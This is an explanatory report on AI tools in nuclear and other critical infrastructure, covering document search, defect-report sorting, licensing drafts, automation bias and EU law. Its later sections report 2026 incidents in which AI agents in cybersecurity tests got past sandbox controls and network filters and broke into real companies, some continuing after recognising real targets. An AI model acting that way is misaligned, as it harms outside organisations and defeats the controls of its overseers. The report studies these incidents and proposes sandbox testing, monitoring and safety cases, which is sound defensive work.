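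World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes what the assistant, NIVA, does. It answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. It also finds accounts of past problems by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets the user ask questions about them. Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. NIVA searches shared industry material and doesn't operate plant equipment.

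An engineer who checks an answer against the original documents can catch an invented rule or a misquoted limit, but not a report that the search missed. If a valve has failed at four plants and NIVA finds three of the reports, everything in its answer may be correct and the engineer still won't know about the fourth failure.

Plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the first users. Most of the public information about NIVA's performance comes from Atomic Canyon and its partners, and the launch announcement gives no error rate. According to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all 94 operating US reactors can now bring AI into their work and that most have started. These figures show that AI is spreading quickly, but they don't measure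 how well it works.

Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which searches a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The company announced the first installation, at Diablo Canyon, in November 2024. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear power for AI, AI for nuclear power* reports that the plant's owner, PG&E, aimed to cut searches from hours to seconds. Neutron needs tighter protection than NIVA because a plant's records include the kinds of engineering documents that the nine agencies consider most valuable to attackers.

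Both tools may gain new functions. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) found that PG&E and Atomic Canyon intended to keep AI's uses at the plant limited for the foreseeable future but didn't rule out a larger role. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA. Slides from EPRI and its partners listed it for the second quarter of 2026, but at the launch in August, Atomic Canyon was still aiming for a pilot later in the year. An assistant that suggests why a pump has stopped would be much closer to advising operators than one that finds a standard, so it deserves a new review even if it uses the same documents.

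Some operators let their staff build AI tools. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes agents that Southern Nuclear employees built with Microsoft's Copilot for maintenance, operations and safety, with thousands of recorded uses. The people who do a job know which tools would help, but if anyone can add a tool, the company will find it harder to keep a short list of approved functions.

### Nuclearn and the defect reports

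Workers at a nuclear plant write a condition report whenever they find something wrong, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff then decide how serious each problem is and who should deal with it. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost of this process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and notes that people make mistakes in it. The process is part of a corrective action program, which EPRI calls a foundation of nuclear safety culture but also a heavy burden on staff.

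Nuclearn sells a tool called CAP AI that sorts condition reports and sends each to the right people. About half of the US nuclear fleet uses it, according to SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*. SJF also describes one case in which CAP AI and a second Nuclearn tool automatically processed 87 per cent of more than 38,000 reports. It claims that the tools were 99.95 per cent accurate and saved engineers over 5,600 hours.

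SJF has a financial interest in Nuclearn and cites no independent check of these numbers, which come from one case. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates the time a plant could save by assuming 40 reports a day, 15 minutes per report and about 50 per cent automation. Those assumptions would give a saving of about 1,800 hours a year.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If it applies to the roughly 33,000 automated reports, the tools made about 17 mistakes. Even one mistake might matter if the report concerned a leak rather than, say, an office chair. It also isn't clear what counts as accurate. If it means agreeing with earlier human decisions, the tool would be marked correct even when it repeated a human mistake.

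A plant could check the claim by having people sort a random sample again without seeing the tool's answers. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 0.05 per cent, they would need about 6,000 reports in a row without a mistake. At 15 minutes each, this would take 1,500 hours, more than a quarter of the time the tools reportedly saved. A smaller sample that concentrated on safety equipment would be more useful, because people would be checking for the mistakes that matter most.

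The consultancy ScottMadden asks whether every report still needs to go to the human screening committee. Committee members can correct the tool if it only suggests a category for each report. But if it closes routine reports without them, they may never see a serious fault that it misclassified as routine. Sending the committee a random sample of these routine reports would help its members notice such mistakes and stay in practice.

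### Paperwork as safety work

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that companies misunderstand what nuclear documents are for. Sofia Guerra (not RAND's Steph Guerra) and Heidy Khlaaf, who both support nuclear energy, wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They are mainly concerned with language models that draft licensing documents, in which an operator has to show that it understands a plant's hazards and has controlled them.

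In their view, writing such a document makes engineers work out what could fail, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A model could produce the same number of pages without anyone gaining that understanding. The operator would then have the document but be less prepared for an accident.

They also describe how an error could cause harm without any AI touching the controls. A model writes a convincing safety argument that leaves out one way a system can fail. A tired reviewer accepts it, the regulator does too, and the plant goes into service with a weakness nobody has considered. An attacker who tampered with the model or its data could cause the same result on purpose. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the dangerous output would be a document the system was supposed to produce.

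The same argument applies, less strongly, to search and sorting. An engineer who reads condition reports every morning may notice that three small leaks have a common cause. If software sends each report to a different team, they may all miss the connection, even though the software sorted every report correctly. But a good search tool may also find a pattern across plants that an engineer would miss, because no engineer could read that many reports.

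Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the handling of data. Licensing tools may need details of a particular project, and some nuclear power knowledge is also useful for making weapons. If the model runs on an AI company's cloud, that company receives information it may not know how to classify or protect. Running the model inside the operator's own boundary would largely answer this objection, but it would not fix a bad safety argument.

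Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence for poor accuracy is dated. In one test of short factual questions, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude got fewer than half right, but these were 2024 models answering from memory. NIVA looks up documents, and newer models are more capable. Guerra and Khlaaf also contrast such scores with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability expected of nuclear safety systems. A quiz score and the reliability of a shutdown system measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how often a model would spoil a licence application.

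Their stronger evidence is a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, who looked for studies of language models that write or assess safety arguments. They found none that compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. They warned that the change in supervisors' work might set those supervisors up to fail. Companies promising faster and equally safe licensing therefore have little research to support that promise, though the review doesn't prove that the tools are unsafe.

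The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. Such a ban would cover drafting licence applications but would probably not affect most uses of NIVA and Nuclearn at existing plants.

### The industry's reply

People who use these tools say experts remain in charge. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI can get an expert between 70 and 90 per cent of the way, but the expert still has to examine the result and is responsible for it. He thinks faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures.

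Other researchers restrict what the model does. Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming is leading a project to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. Her team's language model will link established simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors, but it won't invent physics or make decisions. If it coordinates the programs incorrectly, engineers can rerun the calculation with the same trusted software, which is much easier than finding a gap in a long written argument.

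The industry also points out that doing nothing has risks. SJF says one in four nuclear workers is retiring, and Nuclearn argues that a backlog of unfinished work is itself a danger. Both have a commercial interest, but the point is reasonable. Leaving a fault report for three weeks until a human expert can review it may be less safe than having software sort it in a minute and a person check it the same day.

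To test how much time AI can save in licensing, a US Department of Energy team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Because the AI was converting an existing analysis, engineers had presumably already done much of the thinking that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect. The one-day figure leaves out the time experts need to check the draft. If Harter's estimate applied to it, between 21 and 62 pages' worth of work would remain, and nobody would know in advance where in the draft that work was.

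### How well do people catch automated mistakes?

The reply depends on experts catching the AI's errors. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a systematic review of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated answer over other information. They expect even experienced nuclear engineers to have difficulty spotting subtle omissions. They also think careful checking could take longer than writing the document without AI.

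The evidence for that last claim is a METR study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. The study is a useful warning that people can feel faster than they are. But it tested early 2025 tools on programmers, not nuclear engineers, so it doesn't show how long a licensing review would take today.

An older and better-documented example comes from the electricity grid, though it involved ordinary software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system in an Ohio utility's control room failed without warning. Operators saw no alarms and assumed that the grid was healthy, even when people at neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble. Power lines failed one after another, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian investigation identified the operators' poor awareness of the grid's condition as a main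 cause.

The operators in Ohio were trained, responsible for the outcome and in charge throughout, but none of this helped while they trusted a screen that showed no alarms. An AI system that looks for anomalies can fail silently in the same way, so it needs a separate signal that shows whether it is still working. A plant could feed it a known fault at random times and alert staff if it doesn't respond.

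Relying on AI can also erode people's skills over the years. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that this could happen to operators, researchers and even regulators, and that AI could introduce new kinds of failure. Skill loss is a problem for human oversight, because reviewers see fewer errors as a tool improves and so have less practice when a serious one occurs.

Asking reviewers to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard. A better one would be to have an engineer list the main hazards before reading the AI's draft, then compare the list with the draft. Managers could also insert a few known errors into drafts, measure how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before releasing the document. If reviewers catch only six errors in ten, the plant will know that human review offers less protection than it seems to.

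### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects the infrastructure, or people and property, and its failure could endanger them. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main could qualify, but a tool used only for cybersecurity doesn't.

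The Act requires the company that provides such a system to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, document how it works and build in automatic logs. The company must also test the system for accuracy, robustness and security, and design it so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

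These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment mentioned earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems in this category. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

A document search tool like NIVA would probably fall outside the category, because it doesn't directly protect equipment or people. A tool that sorts defect reports is less clear-cut, since a plant might rely on it to flag dangerous faults. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The industry keeps equipment for decades, so some of these exempt systems could run for a long time.

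## What have sandboxes failed to prevent, and how can they be tested?

An operator has to test the sandbox as well as the AI system inside it. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that should have kept them in.

### The 2026 incidents

The most serious case began in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, which had controls meant to keep its agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents overcame the controls and, in July, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

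The other three companies had trouble in tests run with Irregular, which evaluates AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations because the test machines had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

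Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. One of its models had hacked another company after Irregular gave it internet access by mistake, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta was still investigating, and Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests securely.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular that should have had no internet access. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google as saying it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

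In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

### Missing boundaries and broken ones

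In the Irregular tests, the models didn't have to break out because the internet connection was already open. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape". Trying to reach the internet from the test machines beforehand could have revealed the fault, and Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route would have helped.

In the July case, by contrast, OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandbox allowed them to use. A check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. The best protection against unknown flaws is to offer fewer services and put a second barrier behind each one, so that a single flaw isn't enough to escape.

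The incident of 20 September is harder to classify. An agent overcame a control by getting past a filter, but the filter was also badly configured because it left a route uncovered. Operators therefore need protection against both misconfiguration and agents that overcome controls.

Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised the companies were real. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test But Stopped* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a generous reading, since Gemini had already entered the systems. ETV Bharat says that Claude, by contrast, did not stop. In Anthropic's account, one Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped.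 A model's good judgement helps, but an operator can't rely on it to contain the model.

### What carries over to a narrow tool

Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened in internal tests rather than in customers' deployments. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents had general tools, fewer safeguards than the public versions, and instructions to break into something. The hypothetical laboratory's tool has three functions, none of which runs code or opens a connection.

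That list would have made the forgotten internet connection in the Irregular tests much less dangerous, because the model would have had no function that could use it. The list would also have kept OpenAI's agents away from the internal service, because a model that can only propose a count or a comparison can't write its own request and send it to that service. But OpenAI and Irregular couldn't have used such a list, because they wanted to know what the models could do with general tools.

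A short list of permitted functions restricts the model, but not the ordinary software that opens files and runs those functions. If an attacker took over that software through a flaw, they could ignore the list and use any connection that had been forgotten. The laboratory's engineers might also maintain the tool with a general coding agent, the kind that caused these incidents. If they ran it inside the same boundary, it would be operating beside the laboratory's pathogen records.

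OpenAI's investigation found another cause that applies to narrow tools. Agents that could neither finish a task nor give up tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The "unclear" answer that the laboratory permits serves the same purpose.

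After the incident, OpenAI designed and ran its own test of how much its usual safeguards would have helped. In this test, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The result suggests that testing the models without these safeguards was much riskier than normal use, but a hundredth of a high rate can still be too high for a laboratory that holds dangerous data.

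Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, asked in Osmonbekov's article what chance other organisations have if the leading AI companies can't contain their own models. This is a serious objection for general agents, because a waterworks has far fewer security staff than OpenAI. It is weaker for a narrow tool, because the waterworks can remove most of the abilities that OpenAI had to contain.

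### Which restriction stops which harm?

The incidents mostly involve models that act outside their instructions, which is only one of the five sources of harm. The table below rates each restriction on its own, assuming it works as designed.

| Source of harm | Who may use it | Where it runs | Which functions | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | **Reduced.** Vetting turns away some people, but others pass | **Untouched.** The user has a valid account | **Reduced.** The user can't ask for the hazard list, but can combine permitted answers | **Reduced.** Each answer carries little, but the user can remember it |
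| Hostile text in the input | **Untouched.** Whoever writes the text needs no account | **Reduced.** A misled model can't contact outsiders, but the records are inside with it | **Reduced.** The text can't add a function, but it can change an answer | **Reduced.** A short answer has little room for stolen data |
| Model acts outside its instructions | **Untouched.** It can happen with honest users | **Reduced.** The model can't reach other systems, but can reach what is inside | **Prevented.** The checker refuses every unlisted action | **Reduced.** The check can stop a strange result, but not a change made inside |
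| Staff accept a wrong answer | **Untouched.** Honest, qualified people make this mistake | **Untouched.** An isolated model can still be wrong | **Reduced.** A narrow function is easier to test, though "no match" gives no reasons | **Untouched.** The check looks for secrets, not errors |
| Insider or intruder copies the files | **Reduced.** Vetting and separate accounts limit who can get near the files | **Reduced.** There are fewer ways in, but administrators still have access | **Untouched.** They don't use the functions | **Untouched.** A copied file bypasses the check |

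Only one of the 20 ratings is "prevented", and it holds only if the checker has no flaws. OpenAI likewise believed that its sandbox worked as designed. The reason to use all four restrictions is therefore that they fail in different ways, so an attacker who gets past one may still face another.

No sandbox can erase a user's memory. A researcher in a TRE such as OpenSAFELY sees her results before the output check, so the check can't stop her from remembering them. The laboratory's tool reduces this risk for counts, because it shows the user the number only after the check. The risk is greater when the tool flags unusual cases, because staff have to open and read them.

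A user can't memorise thousands of records but can easily remember one short, harmful fact. The laboratory can reduce this risk by letting fewer people read the flagged files and by dividing the cases among them. It can also make them sign an agreement, which may deter them from misusing what they remember.

Wrong answers are the harm the restrictions do least to prevent, and they are more dangerous when staff rely too heavily on the tool. The laboratory has to look for these errors separately, by giving the tool cases with known answers and letting staff challenge results that don't fit what they see.

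### Stating a claim that a test can support

Singh and colleagues offer a stricter way to describe a sandbox test than "we tested it and it is secure", which could mean many things. The tester has to state the system, the test environment, the assumptions, the available means of intervention and the method of measurement. They then report which property the system had in the cases they ran, and how uncertain that finding is. They state any claim about real use separately, because it goes beyond what the test measured.

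The laboratory might find in testing that none of 300 hostile notes made the tool release anything except an approved answer. To conclude that no clinic's note will ever do so, it must make several assumptions, such as that the test notes resemble the ones an attacker would write and that the log would have recorded a leak. In the Irregular tests, the companies assumed that there was no internet connection and told the models so, but nobody had checked.

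Singh and colleagues list 15 dimensions on which evidence can be strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. The dimensions include containment, the quality of the records, realistic attacks and, for physical equipment, accurate timing. A claim usually depends on only some of them. Timing matters a great deal when testing an AI that controls a pump, but very little when testing with the laboratory's hostile notes.

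The overall grade follows a weakest-link rule:

L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim about real use, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions that the claim can't do without, and e(d) is the strength of the evidence on dimension d. L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have. Unclear evidence counts as absent. Suppose the laboratory grades its claim about hostile notes like this:

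| Dimension | The laboratory's evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Staff tried every forbidden route while the tool was running | Strong |
| Observability | The log shows every proposed call, decision and released answer | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Staff kept the model version, settings and test notes | Strong |
| Attack and fault injection | One engineer wrote all the hostile notes | Weak |
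| Transfer to real use | The invented notes look realistic, but nobody has compared them with real ones | Moderate |

The claim's overall grade is weak. Running the same engineer's notes another 1,000 times would not raise it, because those notes cover too narrow a range of attacks. If independent testers wrote new notes and the grade for range of attacks rose to strong, the overall grade would rise to moderate. The laboratory would next have to compare its invented notes with real ones.

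Two of the paper's examples apply the rule to cases close to those in this report. In the first, a program detects attacks on SWaT, a test plant for water treatment. Tests there can give strong evidence about containment and record-keeping, but only weak evidence that the program would protect another waterworks, which may have different equipment and attackers. In the second, an AI agent does well with simulated accounts. If nobody has tested the permissions that would restrict it on real accounts, there is no evidence that it is safe there, however high its score.

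The rule is strict and easy to apply, but people still have to judge which dimensions are necessary and what grade each one gets. An organisation that wants to launch a tool may be tempted to drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, which Singh and colleagues say isn't allowed. They add that the final grade isn't a probability, and that strong evidence on every dimension doesn't prove that the whole system is safe. Their examples illustrate the method and don't report new experiments, so the paper doesn't show whether sandboxes with better grades fail less often.

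### Testing before launch

The laboratory could test its tool in six steps:

1. Write down the claims, and decide in advance which results would stop the launch.
2. Fill a copy of the system with invented records, so that a failed test reveals nothing dangerous.
3. Try every connection that should be closed, from inside the sandbox. This is the check that would have found the fault in the Irregular tests.
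4. Replace the model with a simple program that sends forbidden, malformed and random calls. The checker should refuse them all.
5. Put the model back, and have people who didn't build the tool write hostile notes and look for harmful combinations of permitted questions.
6. Stage a breach, and time how long staff take to notice it and stop the tool.

The fourth step is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model. A checker that works only when the model behaves reasonably is a weak boundary. The result also remains useful when the laboratory changes models, as long as the checker and the functions stay the same.

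The last step tests the people and the alarms as well as the software. Singh and colleagues want a test of an emergency stop to record what triggered it, how long it took and the equipment's final state. They also warn against safeguards that share a weakness with the system they protect. At a power plant, a stop command that waits in the same queue as the AI's faulty commands may arrive too late. A separate switch that cuts the AI's access to the equipment would avoid this delay.

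Tests also need containment. The companies ran their models with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic now says that test environments should meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. The laboratory should therefore finish the third and fourth steps before it gives a capable model any hostile notes.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the laboratory runs 300 independent trials and finds no breach. If the true rate of breaches were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A rate that high is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. More precisely, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which

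(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 0.99 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

If the tool handled 200 similar requests a day, a bound of 1 per cent would still allow two breaches a day. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without a breach. A computer can run that many against the checker, but people can't write that many different hostile notes.

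The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A new model, function or type of note can change the true rate. An attacker also changes it by looking for a method that works instead of picking one at random. A single reliable method can succeed every time, even if 299 others fail.

A small test can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. If those failures had been spread at random, a sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of including one.

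They were also clustered. Four of the six came from one exercise, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real one. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports the same coincidence in one of Google's cases. Someone could have run other exercises thousands of times without discovering this problem. For the same reason, a test that uses 300 versions of one hostile note is closer to one trial than to 300.

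A clean result also means only that nobody noticed a breach. If the laboratory's monitoring catches half of all breaches, the upper bound doubles to about 2 per cent. The staged breaches in the sixth step can help estimate what share the monitoring misses.

### Checks after launch

OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole incident came 54 days later, on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was, so OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. The main problem was that the people with the information couldn't stop the tests.

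In Anthropic's case, the earliest break-ins dated from April, but the company found them only when it reviewed its records in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. A laboratory therefore can't count on outside victims to report that its tool has escaped the sandbox.

OpenAI now has clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The laboratory could adopt this rule with little disruption, since a pause only delays some counts. A power plant could apply the same rule to an AI that adjusts equipment, provided the plant's fallback controls are ready.

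OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring knowing how the breach happened, so the estimate is probably more reliable for a repeat of this incident than for a different one.

The system needs new tests when it changes. Singh and colleagues suggest recording what triggered each new test and which claims the organisation kept or withdrew afterwards. When the laboratory updates its hazard list, it might repeat only the comparison tests. A security patch would require new boundary tests, and a new model would require repeating every test that involves the model's judgement. The laboratory should also retest on a fixed schedule, because suppliers sometimes make changes without telling customers.

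### Tamper-evident audit records

Checks after launch depend on records that nobody has secretly altered. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, RAND, June 2026) proposes such records for biological AI tools. A company that receives an order for DNA can't easily tell whether the customer designed the sequence for a safe purpose. Ordinary documents don't prove the purpose is safe, because people can edit them and each tool keeps them differently.

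Under the proposal, different tools would use a common format to record how a design came about. Each record would include a fingerprint of the one before it, forming a chain. If someone altered Monday's record, its fingerprint would no longer match the copy in Tuesday's, so they would have to rewrite Tuesday's record and every later one to hide the change. Signing keys tied to particular hardware would make this harder, and a shared log that accepts additions but no changes would keep evidence of the original.

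The laboratory could use the same method for its own log. Each evening it might send the log's latest fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, to its regulator. The regulator would learn nothing useful about the records, but could later tell whether anyone had rewritten them. This would protect against an insider who copied the hazard list through the tool and then rewrote the log to hide it. The log would not record copying done outside the tool.

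An unaltered record can also be false or incomplete. A user can enter a harmless purpose to hide a harmful one, or do part of the work with an open-weight model that keeps no records. DNA makers would therefore have to decide how to handle orders that arrive without an audit trail. As long as the system is voluntary, most such orders will come from honest customers.

Berke and colleagues say that the technical parts are mature and have worked in other fields. They see three other obstacles as more serious:

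- No organisation has the authority and rules to run the shared infrastructure.
- The work of keeping the records would fall unevenly on researchers.
- Institutions have few people who can review the records and act on them.

OpenAI's experience supports the concern about review. The company had enough records to reconstruct the incident in detail, but for weeks nobody with the power to act connected the signs. Better-protected logs would not have solved that. Record-keeping, like managed access, would also be much harder for a small university team than for a large drug company.

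Berke and colleagues therefore want policymakers to work out who would govern the system before anyone spends more on the technology. In the meantime, groups of DNA makers could try accepting audit trails from volunteers, and regulators could examine how the records would fit existing rules on risky research. The most important open question is whether reviewers can tell a worrying record from an ordinary one, which a trial with volunteers would show.

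### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Singh and colleagues point to an existing standard, UL 4600, that uses safety cases for autonomous vehicles and machinery. The laboratory's main claim might be that the tool is safe enough for 12 named epidemiologists to compare, count and flag records at one site. Four smaller claims would have to support it:

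- Only those 12 people can use the tool. The evidence would be the login records and an attempt by outsiders to get in.
- The boundary holds whatever the model does. The closed-connection tests and the program that sends forbidden calls bear on this.
- Permitted answers don't reveal too much, even in combination. This needs the capacity calculations and a review of each pair of functions.
- Wrong answers are rare enough, and staff catch most of the serious ones. The evidence would come from cases with known answers.

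This structure helps critics find the weak point. They might accept the first two claims but object that nobody has tested what two users could learn by sharing their counts. The laboratory would then have to run that test, change the function or narrow the claim.

Whether the tool is safe enough also depends on the risks of not using it. Without it, laboratory staff may miss outbreaks or send records to a less secure system. Some risks will remain if the laboratory uses the tool, including that the 12 epidemiologists could reveal what they remember. The safety case should list these risks and name the official who accepted them.

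A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. Singh and colleagues warn that a persuasive case can conceal weak evidence, and that a report can mislead by leaving out failed tests even if everything in it is true. The people who write the case usually want approval, so the laboratory should pay an independent reviewer to look for gaps and show them the failed tests as well as the successful ones. Staff should also write the case themselves, because writing it makes engineers think about what could go wrong, as Guerra and Khlaaf say of nuclear documents.

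The case also needs an end date and conditions for withdrawing it sooner. The laboratory might suspend its approval after any confirmed leak, any new function or any serious alarm that staff left unanswered for more than 30 minutes. Someone other than the tool's developers should have the power to suspend approval, and should practise doing so before an emergency.
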